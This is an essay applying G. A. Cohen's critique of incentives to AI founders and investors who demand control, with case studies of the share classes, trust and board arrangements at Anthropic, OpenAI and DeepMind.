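An investor or founder who wants control over a system that will affect everyone can't reasonably tell the cleaner that someone in another country has no standing to ask. Farrelly points out that Rawls imagined a closed society, which is partly why the debate between Rawls and Cohen focused on the attitudes of talented people and not on businesses that can move abroad. Nobody expected Cohen's Swiss bankers to explain themselves to British voters, but the bankers only wanted good terms for their money and weren't asking to govern Britain.

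### What a founder could answer

Suppose a founder tells the cleaner, "I will not build this unless I control it." She may not be threatening him. Cohen mentions that many philosophers distinguish a threat, which people make to gain leverage, from a warning, which describes what they would do anyway. A founder who would rather stay at home than share control is giving a warning. But as Cohen noted, so is a kidnapper who is fond of children and would prefer to keep the child. The cleaner wants to know why the founder won't build it without control, and her sincerity doesn't explain that.

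Her most honest answer would be that she wants power. Some of that desire is innocent, since many people like to choose their colleagues and hate having a boss. The cleaner may well sympathise, because this is the builder's own working life. But what an AI does in hospitals and courts affects other people's lives, and the builder's freedom to choose a job doesn't include the freedom to decide that.

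The personal prerogative doesn't help the founder much either, since it permits only limited self-interest. Paul could say how much money he needed and what it was for, but a wish for power has no natural limit, and as the founder gains power, the cleaner has less say.

Society could offer the founder fame instead. Cohen considered the objection that people who work for glory would replace inequality of money with inequality of status. He admitted he had no full reply, but thought status raised different issues for egalitarians whose main complaint is that some people lead needlessly hard lives. The cleaner loses very little if the founder becomes the most admired engineer in the world. If she turns down both fame and a fortune and holds out for power over the cleaner, he does not have to accept her desire for it as a reason to give it to her.

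She might say instead that rivals will build the AI anyway. That may be a reason to build it, but it doesn't explain why she would refuse to build it without control. It also weakens her bargaining position, because the cleaner would then get his medicine without her. She could add that a company with one person in charge makes decisions faster. This might justify giving her control while the race lasts, but not afterwards.

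The founder's rivals also have choices. In Cohen's example, Soviet generals and the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement could each argue that the other side should back down, because bloodshed was terrible and they would not back down themselves. The heads of two AI companies are in much the same position when each says that the other will go ahead regardless. The cleaner could ask each of them whether they would slow down if they could check that the other had. If the founder says no, her rivals are not her only reason for building the AI.

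Cohen thought it strange for rich people to describe their own choices as a reality that everyone has to accept. An AI founder can't end a race alone, so this criticism is less fair to her than to a kidnapper. But she can support an agreement to end the race and avoid making it worse.

The builder's best answer is that other people would misuse the AI. Her own choices don't make this true, so she is more like Cohen's police officer than his kidnapper. The cleaner has as much reason to fear misuse as she does, so she can give him this answer without embarrassment.

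But then she is asking for trust rather than a reward. Under the incentive argument, society gives her control because she won't work without it. If the worry is misuse, society should give control to whoever would use it best, which may be somebody else, even if that person would have built the AI without it. To judge whether to trust her, people need to know how she has behaved when keeping a promise was against her interests, whether outsiders can check what she does with the AI, and who would take over if she died. They can learn almost nothing about this from the lowest offer she would accept.

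They also need to compare her with the right alternatives. Suppose these are the chances of serious misuse:

| Who builds and controls the AI | Chance of serious misuse |
|---|---|
| A rival | 20% |
| The founder, alone | 10% |
| The founder, sharing control with people who can stop her | 4% |

The founder is right that her control would be half as dangerous as a rival's. But shared control would be safer still, and that option is unavailable only because she refuses to build the AI if she has to share control of it. If she is worried about misuse, she should be the first to choose shared control.

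She could reply that the 4 per cent is too low, because a group might quarrel in an emergency or a government might pressure the group's weakest member. If sharing control raised the chance of misuse to 15 per cent, she would be right to refuse. This is a respectable argument, but it requires evidence about how boards and governments behave, and she is a poor judge of that evidence because she gains from one of the answers. Her rivals can also make the same argument about her, and at most one of them can be the only person who is safe to trust.

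Investors can hardly use this answer at all. Having $100 billion to spend is no sign that someone would use an AI well.

### Where the kidnapping comparison breaks down

The public has no right to an AI that nobody has built, unlike the parents, who had a right to their child before the kidnapper arrived. If the founder refuses to build it, the cleaner is no worse off than before. Cohen acknowledged major differences between withholding a hostage and withholding labour, and his argument didn't depend on a prior right. Still, the founder has done nothing like taking the child, which is much of what makes the kidnapper so awful.

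This doesn't mean that she may set any condition she likes. Suppose a walker won't throw a rope to a drowning stranger unless the stranger promises to obey him for life. He hasn't taken anything from the stranger either, but his condition is still wrong. Building an AI takes far more effort and money than throwing a rope, so the founder can reasonably ask for a large payment, but the extra burden doesn't justify asking for obedience.

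Refusing to build an AI may also be the right thing to do, whereas a kidnapper is never right to keep the child. In Cohen's example, the worst off always gain when talented people work harder. With a dangerous technology they might lose, and what people should say to the founder depends on which outcomes are best for the worst off:

| Outcomes for the worst off, from best to worst | What follows |
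|---|---|
| Shared control, founder's control, no AI | She has to explain why she rules out the best outcome |
| Shared control, no AI, founder's control | Society should reject her terms |
| Founder's control, shared control, no AI | She has a good case, if she can show that this order is right |
| No AI, then either of the others | She should refuse to build it at any price |

Cohen's critique fits the first row, where the founder is most like the managers he describes. In the last row her refusal would be admirable, but it would not depend on who was in charge. A founder who refuses because an AI is dangerous will normally set conditions about the AI, such as tests it has to pass or a reliable way to switch it off. If her only condition is that she controls it, she must think that her control would make it safe, and she is again asking others to trust her.

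### Why control is harder to justify than pay

Cohen thought an unjust society should often pay incentives grudgingly. If so, perhaps it should sometimes grant control grudgingly too. But such a compromise makes most sense when people can reverse it. Cohen quoted John Stuart Mill, who called pay in proportion to output a "compromise with the selfish type of character" that existing institutions had formed. Mill thought it expedient until better education had changed people.

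Society can revise a compromise over pay. When Cohen gave his lectures, the Labour Party was proposing to return Britain's top tax rate to roughly its level before the 1988 cut. If a government lets a founder become too rich, the mistake may be expensive, but the government can repair most of it later by taxing her fortune and spending the money on people like the cleaner.

Control is different because the person who has it may be able to stop others from taking it back. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that society has trusted the wrong founder, in which case each year of her control does one unit of harm. If the next government can remove her after five years, the expected harm is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 units. If nobody can remove her for a century, it is 10 units, which is 20 times as much even though the chance of having chosen badly is the same.

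Large fortunes aren't fully recoverable either, because they can buy the political influence that worried Rawls. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen point out in *Wealth and Power* that before modern times people commonly assumed wealth and power went together. In the tenth century a Byzantine emperor banned poor peasants from selling their land to nobles. He said he was protecting the peasants, but Bennett and colleagues think he probably wanted to stop the nobles from becoming strong enough to challenge him.

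A founder with a trillion dollars would first have to turn her money into influence, and voters, journalists and other rich people could resist her while she tried. If she instead controlled an AI that courts and ministries already relied on, she would have power from the start.

How much this matters depends on the kind of control she wants. Society can take back a board seat that expires after seven years almost as easily as it can raise a tax, so it might reasonably offer one to a founder it doesn't much admire. Extra weight in the goals of a superintelligent AI could last forever, in which case people could never replace the compromise with something fairer.

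## What Anthropic's investors and founders accepted

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time. Buyers got a full claim on profits but almost no power, so the sale tested whether investors would pay for a stake in an AI company they couldn't control. They bought about $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and seven technology companies paid another $26 billion for shares with even weaker voting rights. The founders, who had promised to give away most of their own shares, kept a majority of the votes.

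### Five classes of share

Anthropic divided the rights of ownership among five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and earlier shareholders, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Full |
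| F (one share) | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | None |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Only on a few specified matters | None |

The general vote covers whatever ordinary shareholders decide, including the election of three of the seven directors. The founders win it whenever enough of them agree. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders keep 50.1 per cent of this vote even if Anthropic sells more Class A shares. Founders who hold ordinary shares with ten votes each don't have that protection, because their majority shrinks as the company issues more stock.

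The trust elects the other four directors, although one of its choices needs an additional approval. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders therefore can't choose the whole board, despite their majority in the general vote. The trust has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.

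Buyers also accepted a weaker claim on profits than most shareholders have. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, so the directors could give up some profit for safety. Five months before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that this might lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

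### How the founders or the trust could lose their powers

Class F can end, unlike Musk's extra votes at SpaceX, which have no end date. According to Lichtenberg, it disappears if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the founders in that company decides how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't form a majority, the votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders in effect decide.

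Wise (2026) objected in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four founders can control the general vote. If the same majority rule applies after some founders leave, two could control it once only three remain.

The trust would still choose most of the directors after Class F ended, so the public would not be in charge. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. American companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers.

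It is harder to establish who could overrule the trust. Well before the listing, AI Lab Watch complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it on terms Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a law paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. But the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the charter Anthropic adopted that September. Under that charter, the trust's special share could become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. The writer guessed that any power to dissolve the trust lay in the trust agreement, which was still private.

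Anthropic then changed its charter again for the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the new terms and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. That would explain why staff have a class of share that votes on only a few matters. The writers may disagree partly because each described the terms at a different time.

Critics also doubt how independent the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, described choosing five people for such decisions as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Frazier noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which might protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Before the trustees appoint a new colleague, they must notify a committee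 of Anthropic's board that includes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president.

### What shareholders gave up

The public offering covered only about 6 or 7 per cent of Anthropic's shares, so the buyers would have had little power even if every share had carried one vote and Class F had not existed. They did give up the chance to join other outside shareholders in outvoting the founders and replacing some of the directors.

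That chance is one protection against hold-up, but investors bought the shares anyway. The banks that ran the sale used their option to buy 147 million extra shares. Zinner reported that the shares closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading, about 7 per cent above what the first buyers had paid.

Perhaps buyers would have paid more for shares with real voting power. If they would have paid $88, Anthropic lost $5 on each of the 1.1 billion shares it sold, or about $5.5 billion. This would show that investors like having votes, but not that they need them, because they still paid Anthropic $91.6 billion without them. (The rest of the $93.5 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling.)

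People who had invested before the listing gave up more, since together they owned most of the company. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked them to approve the founders' voting majority. They evidently did, because the new charter took effect. But they had already invested, and a listing would make it much easier for them to sell, so their consent is weak evidence of what they would have demanded at the start.

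The investors' original terms are better evidence. Before the listing, according to loops, holders of preferred shares, the kind private investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors. Holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the brother and sister who run the company, and the trust elected the rest. Under some earlier versions of the charter, the decisions on a list that has not been published needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61 per cent of the board. That meant five of the seven directors, so the investors' director could not block something that five others supported.

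Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing, according to Mowshowitz. Unlike SpaceX's public shareholders, those investors could not sell their shares on an exchange. So it is hard to argue that investors accept a lack of control only when they can easily sell their shares.

loops thought that a private agreement between Anthropic and its investors probably gave their director some further powers. If they included vetoes over matters such as new share issues, these investors wanted the narrow protections that the danger of hold-up can justify. But a few vetoes and one seat in seven are a long way from control of the company, let alone control of what its AI does.

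### Partners with influence but no votes

Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic but have no votes on general matters. Their combined stake is larger than the quarter that Musk thought would give him strong influence at Tesla. Zinner put Amazon's stake after the sale at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent, before the extra shares that the banks bought.

But they have other ways to influence the company. Anthropic can't train or run Claude without chips and data centres, and its filings put its commitments to buy computing at $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Five of the seven companies that bought Class N shares in November already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing,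 which deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A supplier could use rights like these to pressure Anthropic, though Zinner stresses that their existence doesn't show anyone has done so.

Suppliers that invest in Anthropic can also profit from selling to it, which ordinary investors can't do. Suppose a chip maker buys $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic spends $1 billion on chips that cost the maker $400 million to produce. The maker earns $600 million on the chips, so it would lose only $400 million overall even if the shares became worthless. Such a company might accept terms that a pension fund would reject.

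Almost half of the $26 billion from the private sale in November was money that Google and AMD had already promised. Google's $10 billion came out of $20 billion in financing that it had agreed to provide under certain conditions, and AMD's $2.5 billion came out of an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion.

Competition authorities have investigated how much influence Amazon and Google have over Anthropic. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the two companies' partnerships with Anthropic and on Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The AI companies also had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over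 Anthropic. It had closed its inquiry into Amazon two months earlier because the deal fell below the thresholds in British merger law, so it did not have to decide how much influence Amazon had.

These investigations suggest another reason a partner might choose shares without votes. Google competes with Anthropic, and a large block of votes in a competitor could lead to a merger investigation. Partners may also lose little money by giving up votes, because Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. Google can probably sell its stake for about as much as if the shares had always carried votes.

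The partners had no votes, but some had useful contracts and some may not have wanted votes, so they are weaker evidence against premise 2 than the size of their stakes suggests. Even so, the conditions that Zinner describes mainly help suppliers get paid. They give suppliers some power over a company but not control over what it does, just as a landlord who can evict a shop for not paying rent doesn't get to decide what it sells.

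### Whether Anthropic is a special case

Buyers may have accepted these terms because they trust Anthropic's founders in particular. Someone who admires how the founders have run the company might give up a vote to them but not to anyone else. If so, we can learn little from the sale about what other AI companies would have to offer.

Figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, count against this as a full explanation. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's finding that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Investors accept shares with weaker votes from many founders, and few of those founders say they are protecting humanity.

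Ritter also found that these investors have done well on average. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with two classes of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves performance. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are already eager to buy, so the companies that grant them may have been stronger to begin with. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder with permanent control gets old or loses interest.

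Not everyone who buys shares in a giant company has thought about its voting rules. Index funds have to buy whatever is in the index, and many people buy because they expect the price to rise. But premise 2 is about whether the money will arrive, and money from these investors can fund data centres as well as any other money.

Anthropic's record therefore gives good reason to reject premise 2 for investors in an established AI company, but it is less informative about new companies. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter. Nobody knows whether investors would invest on the same terms in a new company that needed $100 billion before it had any customers.

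### What the founders kept

The founders arranged to hold Class F shares even though these pay them nothing. Lichtenberg reported that each founder also had about 240 million ordinary Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Keeping that pledge would leave each founder with about $4 billion and reduce the seven founders' combined stake from roughly a tenth of the company to about 2 per cent.

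If votes depended on shares alone, the founders would lose most of their power by keeping their promise. Class F prevents this, because a founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say in how the class votes. The founders seem willing to give up most of the money but not control, which suggests that they value control for its own sake or for what they think they can achieve with it.

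They may also want to keep their jobs, and Class F helps by limiting outside shareholders' power over the board. It protects their positions more than their wealth, since they would presumably still own their shares if the board dismissed them. The pledge does not prove that the founders would have done the same work for $4 billion each. Some people, like the person who wanted a billion dollars for her favourite cause, work hard for money they intend to give away, and choosing where $16 billion goes is a kind of influence.

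But premise 2 requires more than a wish for control, and the founders' history suggests that they would have done the work without that control. When the company was preparing Class F, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. By then, they had spent more than five years building one of the world's leading AI companies.

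The best reply is that the founders needed extra votes less while the company was private and they could choose their investors. Once it was listed, anyone could buy shares and try to push them out. The Information reported that the plan's purpose was protection from outside shareholders. The founders had been willing to build the company without Class F, but perhaps they would have refused to list it without that protection.

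Such a refusal would have slowed the work eventually, but probably not immediately. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner put the commitments due in the year starting at the end of September at $70.7 billion. The company could have met those and kept going for a while, but the much larger commitments for later years would have been harder to pay for.

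Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, has no part in Class F. Anthropic left him out of the group of seven but told Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". So at least one person who could be called a cofounder has helped build the company without a share in its controlling vote. His case is weak evidence, because he may never have asked for a share, and being one of eight would have given him little control anyway.

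The seven founders in the group have also accepted limits. None of them can cast the Class F vote alone, and the trust elects most of the board. Musk, by contrast, can cast about 85 per cent of SpaceX's votes by himself. If premise 2 means that founders won't build AI unless each of them personally controls it, Anthropic's founders are counterexamples. A weaker version could still be true of them if they would have left rather than let outside shareholders outvote them, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they would have.

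Anthropic has defended Class F by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Like the founder who told the cleaner that other people would misuse the AI, the company is asking for trust rather than arguing that the founders need a reward. Wise complained that public shareholders have to take the claim on faith because their votes can't change the arrangement. Customers and everyone else Claude affects have no vote at all.

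The share classes also don't settle who makes some of the most important decisions. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's managers must defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Popular AI notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and that executives and staff decide how to build and train Claude. The founders who run the company therefore get much of their power over Claude from their jobs, and a board with a trust-appointed majority could dismiss them.

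## What donors, investors and staff required at OpenAI and DeepMind

Anthropic's trust could one day use its board majority to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its own chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within four days. OpenAI's fundraising record is also longer than the one Anthropic's listing can provide. OpenAI began as a charity and raised its first billion dollars from investors before it had anything to sell.

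### Donors and the first billion dollars

In 2015, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million in donations. Elon Musk, another co-founder, told them this would sound hopeless. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. The company later put the total at $137 million in cash, under 14 per cent of the announced $1 billion. Microsoft and Google each added at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts.

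OpenAI's donors had no claim on profits. Musk co-chaired the board, but other donors don't seem to have wanted much say. In November 2017 Brockman took notes on a conversation in which Musk complained that another donor had given money and never even showed up.

So some people will fund AI research without getting profit or control in return, but they gave far less than was needed. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought the hardware for AGI might cost nearly $10 billion. Six months later, Brockman reported that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. This is decent evidence for premise 1, that builders need a reward. It doesn't support premise 2, because investors ordinarily expect profit.

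### Musk's terms in 2017

By the summer of 2017 Musk and the other founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and they spent six weeks arguing about who would run it. OpenAI published many of their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). It chose which emails to publish while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so the selection may be unfair to him.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares. In an email that September he proposed to appoint four directors, with three other seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected the board to grow to about 16 people, and his four appointees would then make up a quarter of it. He called that fraction his minimum comfort level, and he named about the same one at Tesla six years later.

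However, Musk also proposed that new directors would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his appointees could therefore have blocked every new director, which would have preserved his four-to-three majority indefinitely.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but they no longer believed he would give up control. Musk had apparently said that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was close to AGI. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him, since his reasons kept changing.

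The two men wrote that they had not pressed Musk on control earlier because they were thinking about financial returns and their equity seemed good enough. For a while, then, a share of the profits was enough to stop two leading researchers from worrying about who would control what they built. This is hardly reassuring, but it counts against premise 2.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports several reasons Musk gave for his terms. He wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, which is a reason to want money rather than control. He also said he deserved a majority of the shares. Only his claim that he had been "burned" before by not having full control resembles the fear of hold-up, and a few vetoes might have dealt with that. When the founders discussed who would succeed him, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. This would have given power over everyone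 else to people who had done none of the work, although the wish to leave something to their children does lead many people to work hard.

Musk broke off the talks the day he got the founders' email and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. The investor Reid Hoffman paid salaries in the meantime. Musk then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, and he left in February 2018 after the others declined.

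Premise 2 may well have been true of Musk in 2017, since he left after being offered less than control. But OpenAI continued without him, so meeting his terms wasn't necessary to get the work done.

Musk later sued, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by adding a for-profit company. In private notes from 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, which gives Musk's argument some support. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject the claims because Musk had filed them too late. Fortune reported that the jurors did not rule on whether he was right. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

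### A limit on profits

OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019 on terms new to most investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above this would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI 2019, *OpenAI LP*). The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors.

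The limit on profits did little by itself to deter investors. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and needed an expected payment of $15 million. If success would bring the maximum of $1 billion, the investor needed only a 1.5 per cent chance of being paid, such as a 10 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance that the board then paid out. But the investor could not raise the chance of a payout, because the board could lawfully reinvest everything. The company also warned in its paperwork that it might never make a profit.

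Investors put in more than $100 million anyway, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion. OpenAI had about 100 staff and no product, and hoped to work out how to make money once it had created safe AGI. Buyers of Anthropic's shares in 2026 could see billions in revenue, so the 2019 investments are better evidence of what a young AI company must offer investors, and they suggest that it need not offer control. Still, $1.1 billion is far less than the $100 billion that a new company might need today, and some of these early investors, such as Hoffman's charitable foundation, were unusually sympathetic.

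Microsoft had other reasons to invest. OpenAI had been planning to move its computing from Google to Microsoft, and Microsoft gained rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49 per cent of the profits, according to The Decoder. Yet it had no vote on OpenAI's board, and its rights to the technology excluded AGI, so it might never be allowed to use any AGI that it paid to develop.

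### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 90 per cent of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Investors also pressed for his return, and he got his job back four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Stokel-Walker writes that a later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

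Formally, OpenAI's nonprofit board held all the power. But the staff, with investors on their side, used a form of hold-up against the board by threatening to leave. The threat was believable because Microsoft could offer them jobs and computers.

People disagree about why so many staff signed. The staff had been about to sell some of their shares to investors, and a former employee who signed told the newsletter *Obsolete* (2025) that people had "millions of dollars on the line". The former employee also said that many signers didn't trust Altman but thought the company would die without him. OpenAI's lawyers called it outrageous to suggest that staff were motivated only by money. One former employee can't speak for hundreds of people, and most signers probably had more than one reason.

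This episode weakens some of the evidence against premise 2. If investors know they can get their way in a crisis, they may accept shares without votes because they don't expect to need them. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI start-ups are particularly exposed to this sort of pressure because they depend on scarce talent and on big technology companies' resources. Microsoft's lack of votes therefore doesn't show that it was willing to give up influence.

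But this influence is not the kind of control that premise 2 is about. Staff and investors forced the board to reverse one very visible decision that nearly all of them opposed. They would find it much harder to use a mass resignation to settle what an AI system refuses to do or whose wishes it puts first. And if builders already have this much bargaining power, society has less reason to offer them formal control as well. After the crisis, Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

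### What later investors objected to

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let the for-profit company run itself, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) said that investors wanted to back the company but, at this scale of investment, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". This meant ordinary shares without a limit on profits, in a company with a more standard structure.

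In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its structure. Their statement is the most direct evidence for premise 2 in OpenAI's history, but they were seeking approval for a restructuring. *Obsolete* pointed out that Bloomberg had reported more demand for one of these rounds than OpenAI could accept. Both could be true if some investors stayed away while others wanted to invest more than OpenAI would take.

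The Japanese company SoftBank invested $30 billion in OpenAI, with the right to take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. SoftBank's finance chief said that nothing had really changed from SoftBank's point of view.

*Obsolete*'s explanation for this was that the nonprofit was keeping control in name but losing much of it in practice. Under the old agreement, the company's duty to its mission came before any duty to make money, whereas the new plan would require directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Another possible explanation is that SoftBank cared only about profits.

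OpenAI's investors cared about how the company made decisions as well as about money. But they were asking for directors who had to take their interests into account, which nearly every shareholder in an ordinary company has. An investor can insist on that without wanting to choose the directors, let alone tell them what the AI should do.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed two state officials not to object to its plan, because both supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Delaware's attorney general, working with California's, pushed OpenAI to drop the version that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. The final version took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. OpenAI's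 *Our structure* gives the division of shares at that point:

| Holder | Share of the company | Power over its board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, and more if the share price rises over tenfold in 15 years | Appoints every director and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | A vote on removing directors |
| Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | A vote on removing directors |

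Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the plan. If all shares voted and counted equally, and the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 67% of all shares would have to support it, out of the 74% that the Foundation does not hold. That would require Microsoft's support. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

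The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that the company needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission or sell itself. Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of an AI system even when the company's own safety rules would allow it.

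These powers may be weaker than they look. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. If the Foundation never uses its powers, investors gave up less than it appears on paper.

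Investors did get the financial terms they wanted. OpenAI removed the limits on their profits, and everyone now holds the same kind of share. People who first invested in 2019 did so under the limits, so the later removal can't have persuaded them to make that first investment. The extra profit on it looks like rent, meaning payment beyond what was needed to attract the money, unless OpenAI had to offer it to get their consent to the new structure. Some new investors, however, might have stayed away if the limits had remained.

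OpenAI raised far more money after the restructuring than before it. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware. None of the three could appoint a director. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to AI companies, so, like Anthropic's partners, they may have stood to gain more than a return on their shares. But the attorneys general had in effect tested whether investors would leave if a charity kept the power to choose the board, and the investors stayed.

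OpenAI may sell shares to the public next. In June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion, it filed confidential paperwork for a listing, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. In an interview reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), he defended OpenAI's complicated structure as a way to make decisions that are not obviously in shareholders' interest.

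Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Altman took no shares in the restructured company. He therefore seems willing to run OpenAI without a large claim on its profits, but not necessarily without power. Under the company's safety rules, the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman's power comes from a job that the board can take away, but when it fired him in 2023, he was reinstated within days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

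OpenAI is hard to generalize from because it found the money. If a similar charity failed in 2018 because every investor insisted on control, few people would have heard of it. So we can't learn from the surviving companies how often investors refuse. But one such company is enough to refute the claim that nobody will ever fund advanced AI without control. Someone could still argue that giving builders control would lead to more companies or faster progress, but that argument is about how much extra AI there would be and whether society wants it sooner.

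### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google, which bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, refused to give up control of it. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more independence. One idea was a legal structure used by nonprofits, because the founders thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring.

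Google's refusal is weak evidence for premise 2, because Google already owned all of DeepMind and had nothing to gain from giving it away. It might still have been willing to fund a lab it didn't control. Google later invested billions in Anthropic for shares with no general vote, so it does not always insist on control when it funds AI.

DeepMind's founders are a more informative case, because they wanted independence from Google enough to negotiate for years, didn't get it, and mostly kept working. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, took charge of Google's combined AI lab in 2023 and shared a Nobel Prize the next year for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. The hope of independence may have kept him there until the talks ended in 2021, but it can't explain why he stayed afterward. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, left Google in 2022, but he had moved out of DeepMind before the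 talks ended, so his departure is weak evidence either way.

### What researchers will give up money for

Most people who build AI will never have a controlling vote, whether or not founders get one. The economist Scott Stern studied what scientists want from employers in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). This is hard to learn from salaries alone, because the best scientists can get both higher pay and more freedom, so Stern looked at biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Employers that let scientists publish their research offered roughly a quarter less pay.

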